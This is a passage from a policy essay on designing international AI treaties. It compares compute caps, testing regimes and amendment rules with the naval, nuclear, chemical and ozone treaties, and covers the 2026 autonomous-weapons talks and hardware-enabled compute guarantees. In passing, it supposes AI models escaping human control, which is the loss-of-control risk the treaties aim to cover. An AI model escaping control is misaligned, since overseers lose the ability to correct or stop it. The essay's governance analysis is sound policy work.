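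Because of the exemption, the sixteen-month delay weakens the rules more than it seems to. Every high-risk system that companies launch between August 2026 and December 2027 would have been subject to the rules under the original timetable, but may now be exempt for as long as its design stays the same. The NPT's cut-off date could not prompt a similar rush to beat the deadline, because it was already in the past. Drafters of an AI treaty who want to spare existing models could likewise exempt only those released before negotiations began.

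### What sixteen months can change

AI can change much more in sixteen months than most technologies can. METR's 50% time horizon gives a rough idea of how much. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows sixteenfold during a sixteen-month delay. A horizon of eight hours at the start would reach 128 hours by the end, a little over three working weeks. During the twelve-month delay for regulated products, it would grow eightfold.

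The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's first study, published in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, with signs that the pace had picked up. At seven months, a sixteen-month delay spans about 2.3 doublings, and the eight-hour task grows only about fivefold, to roughly one working week. The calculation also gives implausible results over long periods. The chemical weapons timetable lasted ten years, which is thirty doublings at four months each, and the eight-hour task would become one that takes a person about a million years of continuous work.

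The measure has other limits. It comes mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a company can't leave a model unsupervised on tasks it completes only half the time. The estimates also get very uncertain for long tasks, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean more danger, though a model that can work alone for weeks could probably do more harm if someone misused it or it escaped control.

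For much of what the EU postponed, the time horizon matters rather little. Software that ranks job applicants can discriminate even if it cannot write a computer program, and developers could build such software years ago. The harm from the delay is mostly sixteen more months of unfair decisions, plus those made by the exempted systems. It could grow if employers start to hand whole tasks to AI agents, so that one system finds the candidates, interviews them and rejects most of them. The EU did not postpone its rules for the general-purpose models that such systems can be built on, where fast progress matters most.

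The Testing Treaty covers those models, and its two-year wait spans six doublings at the four-month rate, a 64-fold increase. If the negotiators fixed the tests when they signed, the laboratories might open with tests that every new model passes or that no longer measure anything dangerous. The laboratories would need the power to rewrite the tests during the wait, and some early access to new models to learn what to test for.

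## Drawing the line at a capability or compute level

The Testing Treaty could miss the models that matter if better methods let developers build them below its compute threshold. This could happen even if the treaty starts on time and has well-equipped laboratories.

Drafters of a technical limit have to base it on something easier to check than the danger itself, such as a ship's weight, a bomb's yield or the computation used to build a model. Governments have set such limits on weapons for a century, and their rivals have usually responded by developing weapons just outside those limits.

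### Cruisers after the battleship limits

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in battleships. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), limits "capital ships", meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each replace theirs up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years.

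Aircraft carriers had their own totals. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons, and new ones could not carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it could afford. The negotiators had tried to agree on a total for these ships too. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted, and the dispute grew so heated that the negotiators gave up on a total.

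The navies then competed in building cruisers, the largest ships whose total tonnage was not limited. *Naval Power*, a 1924 newspaper report on Papers Past, listed eight cruisers that Japan had laid down since January 1922, while Britain and the United States had laid down none. The naval writer Hector Bywater accused Japan of forcing the others into a race. The Nelson Evening Mail's *British Cruiser Programme* (1925) reported that Japan's Navy Department called this sensational but confirmed that it was building 21 cruisers and destroyers, against six British cruisers and no American ones. Britain and the United States soon built large cruisers too.

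Navies also treated the limit on each ship as a target. A 7,000-ton cruiser would probably lose to a 10,000-ton one with 8-inch guns, so navies wanted the largest cruisers the treaty allowed. According to the article *Treaty Cruiser*, the limit accidentally set a lower bound on cruiser design as well as an upper one.

Britain would have built some cruisers even without the treaty, because it had long trade routes to protect. But the treaty left the five navies with money and shipyards that they could no longer use for battleships, and they were unlikely to leave either idle.

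The three largest naval powers tried and failed to extend the limits at Geneva in 1927. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, thinks the attempt helped prepare the agreement they reached in London in 1930. The London treaty (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) capped cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches at 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. It also set totals for smaller cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these totals. If a country not bound by them built enough ships to worry one of the three, that power could exceed its own total, and the other two could then build more in proportion.

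Closing the gap took eight years, and the new text left others, including an exemption for surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan responded by building torpedo boats just small enough to qualify and arming them like much larger ships. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing most of the crew.

The limits stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, which was the governments' main aim. They lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, refused to extend them, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. By then tonnage was a worse guide to naval power than it had been in 1922, because aircraft could sink a battleship from far beyond the range of its guns. The Washington treaty had let each navy convert two ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the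 *Kaga*, and both later launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

### Nuclear tests below the line

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty restricted nuclear tests by location. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to explode nuclear devices in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. They could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed their borders. They had wanted a complete ban but couldn't agree on how many inspections it would take to tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

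Testing moved underground and continued for almost three decades. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests in all, most of them after the treaty. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

Whether the move to underground testing was a failure depends on which danger the treaty was meant to reduce. Parents in the 1950s worried about fallout in their children's milk, and moving tests underground largely solved that problem because an underground test puts very little fallout there. The move did little to slow the arms race, because engineers can learn almost as much about a warhead from a test in a deep shaft. The effect of an AI treaty could likewise depend on where the work moves. If a cap on training moved developers into narrow medical models, people worried about superintelligence would welcome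 the change. If it moved them into equally capable models that need less computation, the cap would have changed very little.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union added a size limit by signing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same limit for civilian explosions, such as those for digging canals, because a government could otherwise have claimed that a weapons test was civilian.

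The yield limit was high enough for most of what weapon designers wanted to do. It also didn't restrict the main ways weapons were changing. Missiles were becoming more accurate, and by a standard rule of thumb, a warhead that lands twice as close to a buried missile silo needs only an eighth of the yield to destroy it. Both countries were already moving towards larger numbers of smaller warheads. Better guidance reduced the yield needed to destroy a target, roughly as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given capability.

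They also had trouble measuring yield. Each side estimated the other's from seismic waves, and the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada. American officials who failed to allow for the difference overestimated Soviet yields, and in the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of likely violations. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, although both governments had said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

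### A ban based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use instead of relying on a single technical line. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and is held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, also covers poisons that have not been invented yet.

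Inspectors cannot visit every chemical plant in the world, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, which determine who must report and who gets inspected.

| Schedule | Typical chemicals | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas; very few civilian uses | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Governments declare plants above set quantities, and inspectors can visit the larger ones |
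| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | Governments declare plants that make over 30 tonnes a year; inspections start above 200 tonnes |

A mistake in the schedules does less damage than a mistake in a tonnage limit, because the ban also covers unlisted chemicals. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules, since water companies and factories use it widely. Investigators still treated it as a weapon when they concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018.

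The Novichok nerve agents show how leaving a chemical off a treaty's list weakens monitoring. Soviet chemists developed them in secret, and they were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules when someone used one against Sergei Skripal in England. The attack was plainly illegal, but governments had not been required to declare any Novichok they held for research, and inspectors had no routine way to check for it.

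The parties can change the schedules without a formal amendment. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. Otherwise, the conference of the parties decides. The parties first changed the schedules in 2019, when the conference accepted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. Together, the proposals added the Novichok agents and a further group of nerve agents to Schedule 1.

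The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with them, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. A buyer of Schedule 3 chemicals in a non-party state needs an end-use certificate. These restrictions gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join, and American manufacturers supported ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing sales.

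An AI treaty could copy the trade rules for chips fairly easily, but the purpose test is harder to copy. It would work for deliberate misuse, such as training a model to attack power grids. But a developer whose model escapes control never intended that to happen, and most people who train very large models have legal purposes. To cover loss of control, drafters would have to ban an outcome instead of a purpose, and find a way to tell in advance which projects might lead to it.

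### Why drafters count training compute

Training compute is an attractive threshold because a regulator can know it before the model exists. A developer that books 30,000 chips for 100 days can calculate the total before training starts, and so can a government that knows about the booking. Hacking skill can be tested only once there is a model, and by then the model might already be dangerous or have been stolen. Evaluators can also dispute the test results, as they did with METR's time horizons.

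According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), AI laws rely on compute, despite its imperfections, mainly because it is an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes it as an "initial filter". This role suits an imperfect measure, because a regulator can tolerate some mistakes in selecting models for a closer look if that closer look follows.

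Training compute leaves out several things that affect what a model can do. Of these, the computation used after training to produce answers has grown the most since drafters began to use the measure. Developers now build "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they reply, and they can also let a model make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Two developers could train identical models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under a cap of 10^24, and the one that used a thousand times more computation on each answer would often get much better work from its model.

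A treaty can count post-training compute toward its limit, as MIRI's draft does, but the compute a model uses to answer questions is harder to include, because nobody knows at its release how long users will let it run on each answer.

Distillation also weakens the link between computation and ability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher, so the small model benefits from computation that is not counted in its own total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. If a treaty banned only new large models, developers could keep using existing ones as teachers.

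### A ban at 10^24 and a presumption at 10^25

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), bases a ban on training compute. It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP, the same level as in MIRI's later draft. The EU's AI Act has a much milder rule, under which a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise.

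| | Miotti's draft treaty | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line | Nobody may develop, possess or use the model | The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |
| If the model is harmless | The line still applies | The developer can argue that the model should not count |
| If a model below the line is dangerous | A separate clause bans human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems | The European Commission can add the model by its own decision |
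| Lower line | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP | Rules for general-purpose models apply below 10^25 too |
| Changing the line | The parties review it at least once a year, and a planned agency would adjust it | The Commission amends it, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object |

The EU's line works a little like the chemical schedules. It determines who gets extra duties, and officials can impose or lift those duties for individual models. This suits a measure known to be rough. A developer whose model is wrongly classified has to do some extra testing and paperwork, whereas under the draft treaty it would lose the model.

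The draft treaty also separately bans dangerous systems of any size, which is something like the general purpose criterion. Without that ban, a small model with superhuman abilities would be legal. But the draft loosely defines human-level AI by its performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that several products on sale in 2026 already qualify. In practice, governments would probably rely on the compute limit, because they could agree on whether a developer had exceeded it.

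A compute limit also depends on which operations it counts. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, meaning one on numbers stored as 32 binary digits each. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of a modern training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, avoided this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations" of any precision.

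The ban on possession is also out of date. Few models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP when Miotti wrote in 2023, but dozens have now, and anyone who has downloaded one would be breaking the treaty. The draft says the parties will need to update both thresholds as algorithms improve. But the cap could realistically stay at 10^24, since the parties might review it every year and never agree to lower it.

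### What a fixed cap is worth after three years

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After one year, a developer at the 10^24 FLOP cap could build a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began. After three years, the figure would be 27 times the cap.

The tripling comes from a 2024 study that covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Two analyses from December 2025 found faster rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about 6x a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16x from one way of averaging its data and about 60x from another. The table uses MIRI's lower figure.

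| Gain per year | Worth of a 10^24 cap after one year | After two years | After three years | Cap that would be as strict in year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6x | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 16x | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

At any of these rates, a developer who obeyed the cap could within three years build a model that the EU would have presumed risky at the start. Lowering the cap to keep up would create other difficulties. At 6x a year, the cap would have to fall below 10^22 FLOP, where reporting starts in MIRI's draft, after about two years and seven months. At 16x, sixteen H100 chips could reach the new cap in about four hours by the end of the third year, so inspectors would have to look for equipment that the draft deliberately leaves alone.

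### How much to trust the rates

The estimates are very uncertain, and raising them to the third power makes this worse. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They then assumed that ability depends on training compute in this way:

ability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same ability with e^(Δb/k) times less computation. With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that factor is e^1.77, or about 6.

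k is hard to estimate because isolating it requires groups of models that differ in computation but share the same methods. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Two groups give rates of 4x and 5x a year, and the third gives about 20x. The full range runs from 1x, which would mean no drift, to 50x.

MIRI's method is simpler. For each of several capability levels, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach that level and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't require a value for k, but each trend is fitted to only a handful of models, so one outlier can distort it. The compute required fell by a factor of 30,000 a year at one level and by a factor of only 2 at the next. The author's personal estimate is about 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 200x. After three years,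 a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match what would have taken 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start if the rate were 2x, or 8 × 10^30 FLOP if it were 200x.

A critic in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because the analysis does not count the extra computing that recent models do when they answer. The critic still agreed that 3x a year was too low. Epoch AI's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. So there is decent evidence that a fixed cap would lose most of its effect within three years, but very little evidence about how much it would lose.

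One popular fix is to state the cap in "effective compute", which is the actual computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. A cap in these units would tighten automatically as methods improved. But someone has to estimate the multiplier, and after three years the annual rates of 3x and 16x give multipliers that differ by a factor of about 150. A government with large developers would argue for 3x, its rival might argue for 16x, and both could cite respectable research.

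### Whether the treaty would slow its own drift

All these rates come from years when companies could train models as large as they could afford. Under a cap, progress might be slower even if no one deliberately held back.

MIRI's figures measure how quickly others match an ability after someone has reached it. A follower knows that it can be done, can often guess how the leader did it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. If nobody could train above the cap, developers could still catch up with the best existing models this way, perhaps very fast, but beyond that point they would have no leader to follow. The figure of 4.1 × 10^27 is more doubtful than the smaller ones because it probably depends on there being a leader that the treaty would have forbidden.

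Some improvements also help mainly in large runs. In experiments described by Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from using such designs at ever larger scale, a cap would stop that progress. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the efficiency gap may not keep growing with scale near 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers have historically needed large amounts of computation to develop and check the biggest algorithmic advances. A cap that limited experiments might therefore slow the discovery of ways around it.

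Improvements in training data would be harder to limit, because a team can make them without a record-breaking training run. Epoch AI thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, better-chosen and often AI-generated training data. It also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

This is the best argument for the research limits in MIRI's draft, which would ban work on making general-purpose models cheaper to train. Suppose these limits and the cap together reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 6x to 2x. After three years, a training run at the cap would be equivalent to 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the starting efficiency, instead of 2.2 × 10^26, and the parties would have much longer to agree on a lower cap. Nobody has tried such a ban, so 2x is only an illustration. Governments would also find it much harder to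 detect work such as data cleaning than to count chips.

Evaluators could measure directly how much a compute cap weakens over time. Each year, they could give the same private tests to the best models trained within the cap and compare the results with those of older models whose training compute is known. If this year's model trained with 10^24 FLOP matched an older one that had needed 10^25, developers could reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, regardless of published estimates. The evaluators would have to let both models compute for the same length of time when answering, and keep the questions out of the training data.

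## Who can extend a treaty, and how fast

If yearly tests show that a compute cap has lost most of its effect, the parties have to lower it. How long that takes depends largely on who must agree. If every government must agree, a single government that prefers the old cap can keep it in place for decades. If a majority is enough, it can impose the new cap on governments that voted against it, and a government that expects to lose such votes may never join.

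Drafters of earlier treaties chose very different rules, and their choices had a lot to do with which treaties grew.

### Two speeds in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. At first, it only required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their production and use of three halons. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons were common in fire extinguishers.

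The protocol has a fast procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. A party can then propose a stricter limit, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party, normally six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

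Suppose the Testing Treaty copied this rule, and its parties were six industrialised and four developing countries. If all ten voted, seven votes could lower the compute threshold, provided at least four came from industrialised countries and at least three from developing ones. Even if Norland voted against the change, it would have to test the additional models.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes longer than tightening the limit on one it already covers, because it requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties did both at a meeting in London in June 1990. They tightened the limit on the original CFCs from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and this bound every party by March 1991. They also added more CFCs and two solvents through an amendment, which took effect in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

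In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought the CFC phase-out forward again, to 1996, and set a phase-out of halons for 1994. The treaty had at first only frozen halons, but the freeze put them on its list of controlled substances, so the parties could later ban them without asking anyone to ratify again. This suggests that even a weak limit on the right activity can be useful in an AI treaty, because the parties could tighten it later. For example, if negotiators can't agree to restrict the computing power that models use to answer questions, they could still list it with a very generous limit.

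The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted every stricter limit by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably still helped, because a government that knows it could be outvoted has a reason to bargain for better terms instead of refusing.

### Paying for consent

Developing countries with low CFC use got ten extra years to comply. Several large ones still hesitated to join because their factories would have to buy new equipment and more expensive chemicals. In 1990 the parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of switching. Developing countries hold half the seats on its executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both pressed for such a fund.

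Trade restrictions also made staying out expensive. Parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. For a chemical added by amendment, a country that has not accepted the limits on that chemical counts as a non-party, even if it has joined the protocol. Each amendment can therefore add pressure on the countries that have not ratified it. By 2009 every UN member state had joined the protocol, and all of them eventually ratified the four amendments of the 1990s, though some took well over a decade.

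The industry made this easier. A few companies produced most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of them, but CFCs brought in only a few per cent of its revenue. It had the laboratories to develop substitutes and could expect to sell them at higher prices once CFCs were illegal. DuPont announced its support for international limits in 1986, a year before governments signed the protocol.

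AI chips come from a similarly concentrated industry, so members of an AI treaty could copy the trade restrictions. But a company that must stop training larger models has no safe substitute to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on AI for nearly all their revenue, so they would lose far more from a cap than DuPont lost from the end of CFCs. Testing before release is closer to the ozone case, because a company whose model fails a test can usually fix it and sell it later.

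A tonne of CFCs released in 2010 did about as much damage as a tonne released in 1987, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol could take three years over a decision without the existing limits becoming weaker. A compute cap weakens every year, so its parties would need a fast procedure just to keep it equally strict.

Scientists can also detect violations of the CFC ban by measuring the air, but inspectors have no such way to detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source, and emissions then fell.

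### Chasing the substitutes

Chemicals that replaced banned ones often caused problems of their own. Companies replaced CFCs partly with HCFCs, which also damage the ozone layer, though less. The parties brought HCFCs under the protocol in 1992, and many users switched to HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty had therefore encouraged a shift to a class of chemicals it did not cover.

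Micronesia and Mauritius proposed limits on HFCs in 2009. China, India and several other countries resisted for years, partly because they thought HFCs belonged in the climate negotiations. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. It requires cuts of 80–85% over roughly three decades. Industrialised countries started cutting in 2019, most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, and a group of mostly hot countries, including India and the Gulf states, must do so by 2028. The amendment took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022. The ban on trade with non-parties starts only in 2033.

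That is 24 years from the first proposal to the trade ban, in a treaty that people often cite as the most successful environmental agreement. The delay was tolerable because chemical companies take years to develop a new refrigerant and build factories for it. AI developers who found a method that a treaty didn't list could switch to it within months.

### A test ban that 44 states must ratify

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a much worse rule for taking effect. It requires ratification by 44 named states. These are the states that helped negotiate the treaty and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Several nuclear powers wanted the list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan or Israel could continue.

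India opposed the list and blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Australia and other supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a text by majority vote, and it passed by 158 votes to 3. This got around India's veto over the wording, but India was still on the list of 44 states, so it could still prevent the treaty from taking effect.

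Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can enter into force have not done so. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. About 178 states have ratified the treaty, many more than ratify most arms control treaties.

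The treaty has still had some effect. A preparatory organisation runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all of North Korea's tests. Signing the treaty also makes a new test more embarrassing. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, and the states that have ratified it cannot vote to waive the ratifications that are still missing.

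The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created Latin America's nuclear-free zone, had similarly demanding conditions for entry into force, but each state could waive them for itself. A similar waiver in the test-ban treaty would have let willing states start inspections among themselves in the late 1990s. A strict cap in an AI treaty may not make sense until the United States and China join. If so, the drafters could require ratification by only those two states before the cap takes effect, and let reporting and testing start without them.

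### Conventional weapons, one protocol at a time

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, restricts weapons that injure people excessively or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Each of its protocols deals with a type of weapon or a related danger, and a state must accept at least two when it joins. In 1995 the parties added a ban on lasers designed to blind people, before any army depended on them. In 2003 they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

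The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons originally covered mainly wars between states, but by the 1990s most wars were within states. The parties extended its landmine rules to internal conflicts in 1996, and in December 2001 they agreed to do the same for the convention and its other protocols. The 2001 extension binds only the states that accept it. Around 90 have done so, and it does not cover civil wars in the rest.

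Consensus has worked less well for weapons that large armies want to keep. States that want stricter limits can agree on them without a reluctant power, but they may withdraw if that power threatens them. When the parties agreed only to weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban in separate talks, and they signed it in December 1997. Most countries joined, but Russia never did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left because they fear a Russian invasion.

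### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under this convention for more than a decade. From 2024, a group of government experts had instructions to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting.

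Many states supported going further. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In the autumn, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's review conference, held in Geneva in November, launch the negotiations.

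The UN talks on killer robots started badly when Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and its procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the idea.

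*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and some of his details come from hallway conversations. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its important words in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, since the convention is already a framework.

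At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer said that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

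The parties adopted this weaker version on 21 November. The experts now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, but the decision doesn't commit anyone to binding rules.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Russia's doing. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. Its account of the Europeans is confusing, because it says that European and NATO states supported or were open to a new protocol but lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also lists China and Iran as open to a protocol, which makes Russia and the United States look more isolated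 than they would in a simple split between military powers and everyone else.

People who attended judged the result very differently. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the work would clarify which weapons governments can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

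The new instructions are a small step forward, since the experts used to work on "elements" and will now draft the instrument itself. Leaving out the word "negotiate" matters mostly because it removes some pressure to finish. Even if Russia had accepted the word, it could have blocked the finished treaty in 2028, because adopting a protocol also takes consensus. Campaigners who focus on the wording may therefore be neglecting the consensus rule.

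States that want binding rules can negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. With 163 states in favour, they could probably win that vote. A majority in the Assembly can adopt a treaty over Russian and American objections, but the test ban shows that it cannot make either country ratify it.

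### Amending the AI convention

A single government could also hold up changes to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which only the EU has ratified so far. Under Article 28, amendments can be proposed by any party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers, on which the Council of Europe's 46 members sit. The conference gives its opinion on proposals from a party or the committee. The committee then decides whether to approve the amendment and send it to the parties. It takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it.

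Because every party must accept an amendment, a government that never answers blocks the change just as effectively as one that opposes it. The drafters could have set a deadline after which silence counts as acceptance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for recommended changes to its lists. Under the existing rule, amendments will probably become harder to pass as more parties join the convention.

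As a party to the convention, Japan or Canada could block an amendment at the end but could not vote on the text beforehand, because neither sits on the Committee of Ministers. European governments could vote on the text even if they had never ratified the convention.

Admitting new countries is difficult too. Countries such as India and Brazil, which are outside the Council of Europe and did not help negotiate the convention, can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting them. The convention can therefore expand quickly only when a government extends its own obligations, either by declaring that it will apply the main chapters to companies or by adding a territory.

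The convention leaves room for a coalition. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and Article 27 lets two or more parties apply agreements they have already made on the same matters, if doing so is consistent with the convention's purpose. Norway and Switzerland could conclude a separate treaty on testing powerful models without anyone else's consent. It would bind only those two countries but could take effect within a year or two.

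### Rules built into the chips

Once governments have agreed on a new limit, they still have to write it into law and make companies obey. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening this process by putting the rules in the hardware.

Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor. The guarantee processors in a data centre could exchange signed records, add up the computation in a training run and confirm that the total was below a limit without revealing the exact figure or the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

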